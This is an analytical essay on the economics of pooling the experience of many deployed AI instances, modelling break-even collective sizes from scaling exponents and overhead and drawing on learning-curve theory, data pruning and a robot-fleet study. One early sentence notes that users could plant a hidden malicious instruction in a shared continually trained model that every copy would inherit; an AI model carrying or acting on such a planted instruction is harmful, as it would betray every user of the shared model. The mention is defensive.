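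The firm that owns the consultants can therefore decide separately whether to deploy another copy and whether to train on that copy's records. When extra records are no longer worth processing, the firm can discard them, or keep only the unusual ones, and go on collecting fees. The number of copies at work can then grow past the break-even size, which limits only the pool.

Experience must still be worth at least as much as the overhead of pooling it, and Patel's essay on continual learning identifies further sources of overhead. The developer has to merge the separately updated versions and stop users from planting a hidden malicious instruction in the shared model, since every copy would inherit it. Patel also expects laboratories to subsidise users who let the model train on their sessions, much as Google gives away search, and perhaps to withhold the best models from companies that refuse.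 A subsidy of $5 a day would raise the price of the consultant's experience from $2 to $7.

The firm's experience also depends on what work its clients need. Clients mostly pay for routine jobs, and a copy that does the same job every day teaches the shared model little, as Paxton argued about robots on assembly lines. If the firm sends copies to unusual clients at a discount, or gives copies time to experiment, what the copies learn must also make up for the lost income.

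The by-product argument is weakest once the firm runs out of good clients. Suppose the next thousand copies would earn only $95 a day each against the same $100 running cost. Their experience would then have to be worth enough to cover the $5 shortfall, the $2 for pooling, and any subsidy.

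## When a doubling pays for itself

Patel doubts that a late instance teaches any one copy much. This is compatible with the case for pooling, which rests on the sum of small gains over many copies. Which matters more depends on the number of users, the exponent and the overhead, which the model below combines using round figures. The model is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study.

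Suppose N instances contribute equally to a pool. Each user of the shared model is left with a reducible error of

e₁·N^(−β)

where e₁ is the reducible error after one instance's experience. A user is one stream of work that the model handles, such as one client's account. Let k be what a user gains over a year when error falls by one unit, and let c set the size of the yearly overhead. Doubling the pool cuts each user's error by

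e₁·N^(−β) − e₁·(2N)^(−β) = g·e₁·N^(−β), where g = 1 − 2^(−β)

The factor g is the share of reducible error that one doubling removes, which is 6.4% at an exponent of 0.095 and 29.3% at 0.5.

### Three break-even sizes

Start with a *fixed workload*. The firm has M clients and adds instances only to learn, for example by having them practise on invented companies. A doubling brings in no new clients, and it raises the overhead from cN to 2cN. It breaks even when

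M·k·g·e₁·N^(−β) = c·N

and solving for N gives the break-even size

N* = (M·k·e₁·g / c)^(1/(1+β))

With a *growing workload*, every instance is also a user. After the doubling there are 2N users, and all of them benefit from what the second N instances learned. The overhead still rises by cN, so

2N·k·g·e₁·N^(−β) = c·N, which gives N* = (2·k·e₁·g / c)^(1/β)

Cars provide an example of each arrangement. Waymo test-drives cars in artificial towns to generate data, while Tesla gathers data as its customers drive (Jones and Tonetti, 2019, *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*).

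Finally, suppose that the workload grows but every instance also exchanges messages with every other one, so that the overhead is cN². A doubling raises it to 4cN², an increase of 3cN², and

N* = (2·k·e₁·g / 3c)^(1/(1+β))

In the table, k·e₁ is $100, so removing all the reducible error that remains after one instance's experience would be worth $100 a year to each user. The overhead constant c is $1, and the firm with the fixed workload has 1,000 clients.

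| Exponent β | Fixed workload | Growing workload | Growing workload, every pair communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 3,000 | 430 billion | 4 |
| 0.28 | 2,100 | 340,000 | 7 |
| 0.37 | 1,500 | 30,000 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 3,400 | 7 |

Doubling a collective of 1,000 instances with an exponent of 0.28 is worth $2.55 to each user. With 1,000 fixed clients, the total gain is $2,550 and the extra overhead is $1,000. If the new instances are users too, the gain rises to $5,100 for the same extra overhead. If all the instances also talk to each other, the gain is still $5,100, but the extra overhead is $3 million.

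The best size for the collective is larger than the break-even size, but doubling from the break-even size would overshoot it. With the fixed workload and an exponent of 0.28, a firm that added instances one at a time would stop at about 3,000, which is between the break-even size of 2,100 and the 4,200 that a doubling would produce.

### Users and overhead

At an exponent of 0.28, letting the workload grow raises the break-even size about 160-fold, and making every pair communicate then cuts it by a factor of nearly 50,000. Raising the exponent from 0.095 to 0.5 changes the break-even size only two- or threefold in the first and last columns, but far more in the middle column.

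A more general version of the model explains why. Let the number of users grow as N^u and the overhead as N^γ. Each doubling then multiplies the ratio of gain to cost by

2^(u − β − γ)

If β + γ is greater than u, the ratio falls and doubling eventually stops being worthwhile. If β + γ is less than u, the ratio rises, and once one doubling is worthwhile, all later ones are too. With a fixed workload, u is 0, so the ratio falls by more than half at every doubling. With a growing workload and an overhead proportional to N, u and γ are both 1 and cancel, so only β lowers the ratio, which is why that column is so sensitive to β.

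The break-even size is just as sensitive to γ. If overhead grew as N^1.1, the 430 billion in the table would fall to about 230,000. If it grew as N^0.9, there would be no break-even size.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar dependence on the number of users in a model of a whole economy, where firms learn from data that their customers generate. In the model, sharing data gives larger economies an extra advantage only if the number of firms using each firm's data grows with the economy. The advantage remains if every firm sells its data to a quarter of all firms, but disappears if each sells to only ten others. In their numerical example, output rises with the amount of data raised to a power of only about 0.06. Even so, consumption per person is about twice as high under the best allocation as when the law forbids selling data, because each firm learns from tens of thousands of times as much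 data. Jones and Tonetti present the example as an illustration of the forces involved, not as an estimate for the United States.

The amount of use also affects how much data is worth training on. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, minimise the total computation for training a language model and then running it:

6·P·D + 2·P·D_use

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and D_use is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. The comparison holds quality fixed, so a smaller model has to train on more data. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that follows the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer who expects 10 trillion tokens of use should train a model of 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much data. This saves 28% of the total computation. A developer who expects very little use gains almost nothing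 by departing from the rule.

A firm with many users can therefore have good reason to train on more experience even if its model gets no better. But it also has a reason not to enlarge the model every time the pool doubles, because training computation would then grow with the square of the pool, as the number of messages does in the last column of the table.

How a firm organises its instances also affects γ. Suppose it splits the instances of the last column into teams of six that communicate only among themselves, while all the teams still share one pool. Each instance then has an overhead of $6 however many teams there are, and at an exponent of 0.28 the break-even size rises from 7 to about 560. How a robot fleet handles faults can have a similar effect. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that restarting only the affected robots kept the loss from faults to 1.3% of robot time,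 whereas stopping the whole fleet for ten minutes after each fault would have reduced the number of attempts by about a quarter.

### Why slow learning can postpone break-even

Slow learning leaves more error for later instances to remove. Beyond about 43 instances, a doubling removes more error at an exponent of 0.095 than at 0.5. This is why the slowest learner in the table can have the largest break-even size when the workload is growing. A larger break-even size is a poor reason to want a slow learner, since its users face far more error at every size up to break-even.

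The effect also depends on the early doublings returning well more than they cost. If each user gained only a tenth as much from fewer errors, k·e₁ would be $10. With a growing workload, the break-even size at an exponent of 0.095 would then drop from 430 billion to 13. It would be about 90 at 0.28 and 34 at 0.5, so the collective that learns slowest would have the smallest break-even size. If k·e₁ were $5, even the first doubling would not pay for itself at 0.095, while at 0.5 doublings would pay for themselves up to a size of about nine.

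The break-even size N* is proportional to (k·e₁/c) raised to the power 1/β, so halving the value of a correction divides N* by 4 when β is 0.5, by 12 when β is 0.28 and by nearly 1,500 when β is 0.095. A firm can't estimate what its clients gain from fewer mistakes precisely enough for N* to be useful when β is 0.095.

The 430 billion is therefore not a forecast. Its exponent is also doubtful, because the formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no floor. Jones and Tonetti probably introduced the same fault into their estimates for image recognition by fitting a power law without a floor. They fitted it to other researchers' results, most of them on 10 million to 300 million images, and obtained exponents from 0.033 to 0.143.

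With a growing workload, exponents of 0.28 to 0.37 give break-even sizes of 30,000 to 340,000, which a large developer could reach. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives an estimate of about 7 million for tasks that AI can already do. It compares the tokens that AIs process in a day with those a human worker reads, thinks and writes, using GPT-5, released in August 2025, as its example. On these figures, a collective of that size would be well past break-even, and another doubling would not be worth its overhead. If a correction were worth three times as much to each user, however, the break-even size at an exponent of 0.28 would be about 17 million.

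Even a good fit may not hold at such sizes. Sardana and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the usual range. They found that loss kept falling, but that a curve fitted only to runs in the usual range overestimates the benefit of additional data.

### What the model leaves out

#### The value of a correction

In the model, each unit of error has the same value, but eliminating the last mistakes may matter more to clients than eliminating the first, as in the long tasks that Sinha and colleagues discuss. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, make a similar point about repeated tasks. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of tasks before an error from 99 to 999.

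Suppose a user's gain is inversely proportional to the error, and the work is worth $100 a year to each user when the pool holds one instance's experience. With a fixed workload and an exponent of 0.28, the break-even size rises from 2,100 to about a million. With a growing workload, there is no break-even size, because each doubling is worth more per user than the last.

Irreducible error prevents this from going on forever. If E is the irreducible error and r is a much smaller reducible error, then

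1/(E + r) ≈ 1/E − r/E²

Each unit of reducible error now reduces the user's benefit by about the same amount, 1/E², so treating k as constant is a good approximation again. This approximation is least accurate for a system that could in principle become almost perfect but is still far from it.

#### Errors that block use

Irreducible error can also make doubling the pool pointless. Suppose a client will accept a failure rate of at most 1%, and the reducible part of the failure rate starts at 10% with one instance and falls with an exponent of 0.28. If the irreducible part is 0.5%, the pool needs about 44,000 instances to meet the client's limit. At 0.9%, it needs about 14 million. If the irreducible part is above 1%, no amount of experience will be enough.

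#### Unequal instances

Overlap between instances can raise or lower the break-even size. If new information grows only as the square root of the number of instances, an exponent of 0.28 in information becomes 0.14 in instances. With a growing workload, the break-even size then rises from 340,000 to about 1.1 billion, again because slow learning leaves so much to fix. But if the first 10,000 instances have already encountered everything there is to encounter, the next doubling is worth nothing, whatever the exponent was before. An exponent measured in a small collective doesn't show which kind of overlap a larger one will have.

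Early doublings also help less if the model learned a lot before deployment. Suppose its earlier training was worth the experience of 1,000 instances. At an exponent of 0.28, a doubling isn't worthwhile until the collective has about 160 members, because a smaller collective adds too little to what the model already knows. After that, doublings remain worthwhile until the collective has hundreds of thousands of members, much as before. In practice, a small collective can even make the model worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with only eight robots left the shared model below its starting point on two tasks, possibly because so few robots recorded too few useful successes.

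#### Direct work

The model also leaves out what instances earn or lose by working. With a growing workload, a profit of 40 cents per instance covers part of the $1 overhead and raises the break-even size at 0.28 from 340,000 to about two million. A loss of 40 cents lowers it to 100,000. If each instance earns at least $1, every doubling pays for itself, even if the AI learns nothing from the new instances. Instances that only practise earn nothing, so a firm with a fixed workload has to count their entire running cost as overhead. If each one costs $10 to run on top of the $1 for pooling, the firm's break-even size falls from 2,100 to about 320.

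The table's last column needs the same correction for joint work, because it includes the cost of all the instances' messages but counts only what they learn as a benefit. If a team of 50 wins a contract that no single instance could carry out, the income from that contract may cover the cost of the messages.

### Better algorithms and a lead in data

The calculation so far holds the learning algorithm fixed. Tucker and colleagues find only partial support for the common expectation that better algorithms help firms with little data catch up with firms that have a lot. When systems learn more from the same data, more firms can reach a given level of performance, but firms that already have more data improve too. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the algorithm improves.

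An improvement can act like a fixed amount of extra data, as when a model brings over knowledge from another task. If everyone gets the same addition, it matters most to the firm with the least data and narrows the leader's advantage. Alternatively, an improvement can make every record count as much as a records did before, which gives

e₁·(a·N)^(−β)

A leader with ten times as many instances then keeps the same relative advantage, since both firms' errors shrink by the same factor. At an exponent of 0.28, the smaller firm's error per user falls 1.9 times as much in absolute terms, because it started higher. But if the leader also has ten times as many users, its total gain across them is 5.2 times the smaller firm's. Tucker and colleagues make this point without the power law, noting that the same percentage rise in user engagement brings in more money for a firm with more users.

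Clients with a minimum standard can give the leader a further advantage. Suppose they accept an error of at most 10 units. At an exponent of 0.28, a leader with 1,000 instances starts at 14.5 and a rival with 100 starts at 27.5, so neither qualifies. If both adopt a new algorithm that makes each record count five times, the leader's error falls to about 9 and the rival's to about 18, so only the leader gets the work. In a market where only the ranking matters, an improvement that both firms adopt doesn't change who gets the work.

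Recent experiments support a constant multiplier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three ways of training language models with scarce data and ample computing power. On 200 million tokens, stronger measures against memorising the data matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.29 times as much data, and combining several separately trained models raised the multiplier to 5.17. The fitted exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and floors were almost the same for all three methods. This suggests that the multiplier would stay about the same with more data, although each fit rests on only four dataset sizes. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) relies on the same stability to measure its own gains.

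When the workload grows, such a multiplier reduces the break-even size by the same factor. At an exponent of 0.28, a multiplier of 5.17 lowers the break-even size from 340,000 to about 65,000, and users get the same error at the new size as at the old one. When the workload is fixed, the same multiplier lowers the break-even size by only about 30%.

Tucker and colleagues conclude that a multiplier raises the value of an additional record because each record counts for more. But the record also joins a pool that is effectively *a* times larger. Under the power law for error, the second effect is larger, so one more instance removes *a*^(−β) times as much error as before, or 37% less in this example. Their conclusion does hold if performance is one divided by the reducible error, in which case an extra instance adds 58% more than before. Demand for additional records therefore depends on whether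 clients value fewer errors or longer runs without an error.

An algorithm might also change the exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the improvements they tested acted as constant multipliers on computing power. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older architecture, instead grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower level that took more computation to reach. They infer that such progress has most helped developers with more computing power.

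Their experiments used small models and varied the amount of computation, so they don't show that an algorithm can raise the exponent for experience. If an algorithm did, a lead in experience would give a larger relative advantage, but further growth would be less worthwhile. With a growing workload, raising the exponent from 0.28 to 0.37 cuts the break-even size from 340,000 to 30,000.

### Where the two views part

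The growing workload is the relevant case for Patel's consultants. At a million instances and an exponent of 0.28, a further doubling returns about 74 cents for each dollar of overhead in this example, and at 0.37 it returns 27 cents. If a correction were worth twice as much to each client, or pooling cost half as much, the doubling would pay for itself at 0.28 but not at 0.37. The exponents come mostly from experiments that varied the amount of text, and a collective of instances at work may have a different one.

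The views also differ on overhead. It should grow roughly in proportion to the number of instances if they work as separate consultants sending records to a central model, but much faster if a million of them coordinate on one project. In the second case, even a high value per correction justifies only a small collective.

The length of the tail affects the calculation most directly. In all three cases, the second N instances bring as much new information as the first N did. If the millionth consultant still meets important situations that no other copy has reported, the power law may continue to hold at that size. Otherwise, the gain from a doubling can fall to nothing long before the formula implies it should.

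## How often a late instance meets something new

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel asks what the millionth consultant could still learn. The answer depends on how sharply frequency drops from common situations to rare ones. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) works out this relation for about the simplest possible learner.

### A learner that only remembers

Hutter's learner keeps a table of every situation it has met and the right response to each. It succeeds when a situation is already in the table and fails when it isn't, so its error rate is the chance that the next situation is new. Situations arrive independently of one another. Ranked from most to least common, situation number i occurs with a frequency proportional to

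i^(−(1+α))

where α is greater than 0. A small α means that frequencies fall slowly down the list, which makes the tail long. Word frequencies in ordinary text come close to this pattern, with α near 0.

Suppose a collective has made n observations. It has probably met every situation much more common than one in n, and it has probably missed any given situation that is much rarer. The boundary lies where i^(−(1+α)) equals 1/n, at rank n^(1/(1+α)). The frequencies of all the situations beyond rank i add up to something proportional to i^(−α). Putting the boundary rank into that expression gives the chance that the next observation is new:

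n^(−β), where β = α/(1+α)

Hutter's full calculation multiplies this by a constant that lies between about 0.9 and 1.2 for α up to 1, so leaving it out changes the result only slightly.

When α is 1/9, β is 0.1, and after a million observations the chance that the next one is new is still about a quarter of its starting value. When α is 1, β is 0.5, and after the same number of observations the chance has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value.

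A consultant makes far more than one observation, however. The last column of the table assumes that each makes a thousand.

| Exponent β | α | Chance that an observation is new after the first million | New situations that the millionth instance meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 25% | 126 |
| 0.28 | 0.39 | 2.1% | 3 |
| 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.03 |

At an exponent of 0.28, the millionth consultant would still bring back about three situations that nobody had reported. At 0.5, only about one late consultant in thirty would bring back anything new. Real consultants would probably find less, because Hutter treats observations as independent, while a thousand observations at one client resemble each other.

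In this model, a long tail corresponds to a small exponent α. When α is 0.1, one observation in eight is still new after a billion observations. Patel's guess that learning follows a power law in the number of instances and his reader's reply that even the billionth researcher would see something new could therefore both be right, about jobs with different values of α.

#### Tails that run out

The error falls at a different rate under other distributions. If a job consists of m equally common situations, the error falls roughly as e^(−n/m), where n is the number of observations. With a thousand situations, 37% are still unseen after a thousand observations, but only about 0.005% after ten thousand. Paxton's assembly lines are presumably close to this case. If the frequencies fall exponentially from the most common situation to the rarest, the error falls about as 1/n. Hutter wanted to explain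 exponents below 0.5, which a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters cannot produce in the usual theory. His model produces them only when the distribution has a long tail.

He also tried the learner on real text, the first 20,469 words of a book, where it fails on every word it hasn't seen before. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted to the first thousand observations had an exponent of 0.25, but one fitted to the whole range had an exponent of 0.48. The text contains a finite number of distinct words, so unseen words eventually run out and the error starts to fall faster. A firm that measured its exponent on its first thousand records could likewise underestimate it and expect far too much from its late instances.

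The firm can keep checking β as it grows, since the number of different situations in its records should rise as n^(1−β). If doubling the records adds 87% to that number, β is 0.1, and if it adds 41%, β is 0.5. Hutter shows that the record of whether each observation is new is too noisy to plot, but its running average is smooth after about 500 observations. He notes that his model is formally equivalent to one that Anne Chao used in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species. The hard part for the firm would be deciding when two clients' problems count as the same situation.

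### What a new situation is worth

In a collective that makes a million observations a year, a one-in-a-million situation comes up about once a year, and most situations that first appear late are rarer still. Under Hutter's distribution, a situation that first appears after n observations has an average frequency of β/n, where β is the exponent. After a million observations, the collective would use the average new lesson once every ten years if β is 0.1, and once every two years if β is 0.5.

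Returns therefore diminish for two reasons. A late observation is less likely to be new, and if it is new, its lesson is useful less often. With an exponent of 0.1, the chance that an observation is new only halves between the thousandth and the millionth, while the average frequency of a new situation falls a thousandfold. With a long tail, the millionth instance still meets many new situations, but hardly any of them matter to a given user.

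When the workload grows, a thousand times as many users can apply each lesson. This cancels the thousandfold fall in frequency, so only the decline in novelty remains.

The derivation so far treats every mistake as equally harmful. Suppose instead that mistakes do more harm in rarer situations, in proportion to the situation's frequency raised to the power −s. The same derivation then gives a total harm that falls with an exponent of β − s. If s is 0.2, a mistake in a situation a thousand times rarer does about four times as much harm, and an exponent of 0.5 drops to 0.3. After a million observations, 1.6% of the original harm remains instead of 0.1%. If rare mistakes are less harmful than common ones, s is negative and the total harm falls faster than the error.

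There is some reason to expect rare mistakes to be serious. A commenter on *Value of the Long Tail* mentions claims that people who supervise a mostly automated system get too little practice to take over well, especially in rare, high-stakes situations. A human partner who hears from the AI consultants only twice a year may not be much help with those two cases.

### Learners that generalise

Hutter's learner gains nothing from situations that are similar but not identical to the new one. But a consultant that has handled one badly documented merger would probably do better at the next, even if the details differed. If each lesson covered ten situations of similar frequency, the error would fall as though the collective had made ten times as many observations. Like the better algorithms discussed above, this is a constant multiplier and doesn't change the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5,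 the tenfold gain would remove 68% of the error, but with an exponent of 0.1, only 21%.

The exponent could change if each lesson applied to more situations as the learner learned more. Hutter says his analysis nearly applies if similar situations are grouped in advance, but he thinks it more plausible that a learner's groupings depend on how much data it has. He calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, and he doesn't know whether the relation between α and β holds outside it.

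When the right response to a situation varies at random, real learners also have to average over several examples of it. Hutter finds that this randomness adds an error term that falls with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, depending on the scoring method. When the tail is long, the error from unseen situations falls more slowly, so it still dominates.

#### Skills instead of situations

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the frequencies with which these skills are useful follow the same kind of power law. Learning a skill takes many examples that use it, and the model learns it once its training data contain some threshold number of them. The model therefore learns common skills first, and its error falls with the exponent α/(1+α), as in Hutter's model. They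 describe Hutter's model as arguably the closest earlier work.

If a skill takes 100 examples to learn, the millionth instance can be useful without seeing anything that the others missed, because it may supply the hundredth example of something that 99 of them have already reported. After a million observations, the model is just acquiring skills that come up about once in 10,000 observations. A collective that makes a million observations a year will use each of these skills about 100 times a year. A consultant with a thousand observations would probably never meet a case that calls for one, let alone learn from it.

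The strongest evidence for this account comes from an artificial task. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α at 0.4, which implies an exponent of 0.29 for data. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly. In language models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, however, predictions of most individual words improved gradually over several model sizes. The researchers say this is because most words draw on several skills, but they admit that learning might instead be smooth. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

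They also tried to measure the tail directly, by grouping 10,000 words according to how a small language model's parameters would have to change to predict each one better. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 they expected, and they put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more. So α could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. Over that range, the chance that an observation after the first million is new falls from 59% to 1.5%, so the measurement doesn't settle Patel's question even for text.

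A small exponent can also arise without a long tail. Michaud and colleagues mention a theory by Sharma and Kaplan that relates the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. In that theory, a learner improves by filling the gaps between examples, and the gaps shrink slowly when there are many dimensions. A late instance would then refine what the collective already does without meeting a new kind of case. So a firm that measures a small exponent can't conclude that its work has a long tail.

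### Sending only the surprises

If most of what a late instance records is already familiar, it could send only the rest. For Hutter's learner this loses nothing, because a second copy of a known situation changes nothing in the table. After a million observations, the instances would have sent about 330,000 records at an exponent of 0.1 and about 1,800 at 0.5. The error falls exactly as before for each observation made. Measured against the number of records sent, K, it falls faster:

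K^(−β/(1−β)) = K^(−α)

At β = 0.5 that doubles the exponent to 1, while at β = 0.1 it raises the exponent only to 0.11. Filtering saves the most where the tail is short, but there large collectives had less reason to pool their experience.

Sending only surprising records could change the break-even size a great deal. With a growing workload, the gain from a doubling grows as N^(1−β), and so does the number of surprising records. If the records sent were the only overhead, the ratio of gain to cost would never change, and either every doubling would pay for itself or none would. In practice the firm also has to check whether each record is surprising. If checking costs 10 cents of the $1 overhead in the earlier example and β is 0.28, the break-even size rises from 340,000 to about 1.2 billion. This assumes a perfect filter and a learner that needs only one example of each situation.

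#### Data pruning

*Data pruning* means training on a chosen part of a dataset. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed it for a perceptron, a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. They used another perceptron, trained only briefly, to estimate each example's distance from the boundary, and kept the closest examples, which are the hardest. The error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples when they are chosen at random, but it can fall exponentially when they are chosen well, because each example kept still carries new information.

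That result relates error to the number of examples kept after pruning. To stay on the exponential curve, the developer has to keep a smaller share of the dataset as the dataset grows. At any fixed share, the error eventually returns to the same power law as without pruning. A firm could train on far fewer records this way, but it would still need the additional instances to find them.

The method also depends on judging difficulty accurately. When the ranking perceptron's boundary was off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brought no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit was 46%. A consultant that slightly misjudged what is surprising would likewise have to send a fixed share of its records, so the overhead would again grow in proportion to the number of instances.

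Sorscher and colleagues found better-than-power-law curves for image classifiers too. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most of the selection methods they compared did poorly, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without much loss in performance. Far more could be discarded for a model that had already trained on other images, which did as well with a tenth of a smaller dataset as with all of it. A deployed consultant is in a similar position because it has already had a great deal of training.

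When data were scarce, keeping the hardest examples did worse than choosing at random, and keeping the easy ones worked better. A new collective might therefore do best to share ordinary cases first and surprising ones once it has mastered the basics.

#### What later work found

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep only the highest-scoring ones generally fail once they keep 30% or less of the data. Pruning that heavily changes the mix of examples so much that the training data misrepresents the task. Beating the power law requires heavy pruning, so the paper concludes that these methods can't do it. If the consultants pooled only their unusual cases, a model trained on them could treat ordinary clients as unusual.

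In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) examine when training on a small set of hard examples beats training on the whole dataset. Of the four cases they compared, the hard examples were better only in the one where data were abundant and the source of the training answers was reliable. Using everything was best in the other three. They also analyse a filter that rejects examples whose answers appear wrong. The owner of the consultants would need something like it, since a record can be surprising simply because the consultant made a mistake.

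Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain a puzzle in results from other groups, who trained a language model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On a contest for strong school students, the model solved 53.3% of the problems after training on 59,000 examples and 56.7% after training on 1,000 chosen from them. On the hardest questions, its score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model was already strong on most of the contest and needed only a little refinement, but was weak on the hardest questions and needed many more examples. The comparison is loose because the training sets came from different sources, and one with 114,000 examples did worse than the one with 10,000. Even so, for work that a model can't yet do, a few well-chosen lessons may not replace a large pool.

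*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) reports the most favourable result, which is also the most recent. It studies a linear classifier, trained by a common method, whose error normally falls with the number of examples collected, with an exponent of 0.5. Keeping only the hardest examples, twice as many as the data have dimensions, raises that exponent to 1. In an experiment with 40 dimensions, that meant training on 80 examples however many had been collected. Each doubling of the number of instances would then remove half of the reducible error instead of 29%.

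The proof requires accurate answers, a well-aligned judge of difficulty and far more examples than dimensions. Dohmatob finds that using every example is best when examples are scarce and the judge is misaligned. No method can achieve a better exponent than 1 in this setting, so the selection makes up for a training method that was wasting information. Hutter's learner wastes none, so filtering its records reduces the overhead but teaches it nothing more per instance.

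## What robot fleets of different sizes have learned

Most of the exponents so far come from experiments that varied the amount of data, but with robots, researchers can vary the number of instances. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, a group from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI tested fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots. Each robot collected experience for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so doubling the fleet roughly doubled the experience collected.

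### How the fleet learns

Before the fleet learns from its own work, people teach the model each task by demonstrating it, then watching the robots try it and taking over when something is about to go wrong. Each robot then runs a copy of the same model and attempts the task repeatedly without being shown what to do, while operators mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table.

The model trains only on actions from successful attempts, but the failures determine which of those actions it trains on most often. The system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failed attempt ended and searches the fleet's successes for similar stretches, comparing the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It keeps the ten closest matches, extends each by a second in both directions and samples them more often during training. If a robot drops the lid while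 closing a box, for example, the model gets more training on recordings in which the lid went on, many of them from other robots. This extra weight fades as new failures come in. The robots receive updated versions of the model as they work, and a run takes seven to eight hours.

The group tried this on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone. They tested each resulting model in 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data.

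### Packing phones with 4 to 96 robots

A robot takes two to three minutes to pack a phone. It has to put the phone, a manual, a cable, a charger and a case in their places in a box, then close the lid. The model that people had taught succeeded in 79.2% of attempts before the fleet began to learn on its own.

| Robots in the fleet | Success | Failures in 120 attempts | Points gained per added robot | Attempts per failure |
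|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 | | 2.0 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 | 0.36 | 13 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 | 0.10 | 60 |

Going from four robots to eight raised success by 5 percentage points per added robot. Going from 64 to 96 raised it by about a tenth of a point per added robot. The four doublings from 4 to 64 removed 41%, 54%, 44% and 33% of the failures. Over that range the exponent is

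β = log(59/6) / log(64/4) ≈ 0.8

and from 4 to 96 robots it is about 1.1. Both are far above the 0.28 to 0.37 that researchers have found for language models.

With an exponent near 1, the average number of attempts per failure grows roughly in proportion to the fleet. Between 4 and 64 robots, each added robot lengthened the average run between failures by about a third of an attempt. A factory that mainly cares how often someone has to deal with a failed box would therefore see little sign of diminishing returns over this range. Only the last model in the table reaches 97%, the minimum that Paxton says a useful robot usually needs.

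The gain to the whole fleet from each added robot also shrinks. Suppose every robot makes 100 attempts with the shared model. When the fleet grew from four robots to eight, each new robot's experience produced about 40 extra successes across the fleet. From 32 to 64 it produced 5, and in the last step 10. More robots used each lesson, but the value of a lesson to each robot fell faster than the fleet grew. The owner could still benefit from installing the finished model on robots that contribute no experience. If 10,000 of them made 100 attempts each, an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point would produce 1,000 extra successes.

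Learning this fast makes the break-even size small. In the earlier example with a growing workload, it was 340,000 at an exponent of 0.28, but it would be about 230 at the lower of the two robot exponents and about 80 at the higher. Nobody has measured the real value of a correction for these robots, so the comparison shows only how strongly the exponent affects the break-even size.

If the exponent stayed in this range, doubling the fleet again to 192 robots would remove about half of the remaining failures but raise the success rate by less than one percentage point. To have a good chance of detecting that drop in the failure rate, from 1.7% to 0.8%, the researchers would need around 2,500 attempts with each model, or about 100 hours of packing.

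### How far to trust the exponent

The largest fleets failed so rarely that chance strongly affects their measured failure rates. The 64-robot model failed six times and the 96-robot model twice. If the two were equally good, eight failures would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 2.3% to 10.5% with 64 robots and 0.5% to 5.9% with 96. Given the uncertainty in the 96-robot result alone, the exponent from 4 to 96 robots could be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.5. The paper gives results for one trained model at each fleet size, so nobody knows how much repeating the training would change them.

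The fleets of four and eight robots also left the model worse than it started, so much of the steep early improvement is a reduction in damage. Judging by the 8-robot and 16-robot results, a fleet of about 11 would probably have matched the starting model. Calculated from 16 robots, the smallest tested fleet that improved the model, the exponent is 0.7 up to 64 robots and 1.2 up to 96.

The smallest fleet ended below the starting point on all five tasks. On flower arranging and T-shirt folding, the shortfall was only two or three attempts out of 120, which could easily be chance. On phone charging, success fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots but rose to 90.0% with four. An owner who tried pooling with two robots might conclude that it doesn't work, when four would have shown a large gain.

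Each of these fleets also started with a model that was already partly trained. For phone packaging, that model had learned from human corrections collected in earlier runs with up to 16 robots. The fleet sizes in the table include only the robots used in the later stage.

Larger fleets had more computing power as well as more experience. The group used one training worker, a process that updates the model, for every four robots. Each worker kept a rolling store of 350,000 frames of successful work, or about 100 packed phones. The 96-robot fleet therefore had 24 times as many workers as the four-robot fleet and about 24 times as many successes to search. Some of its advantage may have come from the extra computation. If so, the exponent for robots would be higher than the exponent for experience alone.

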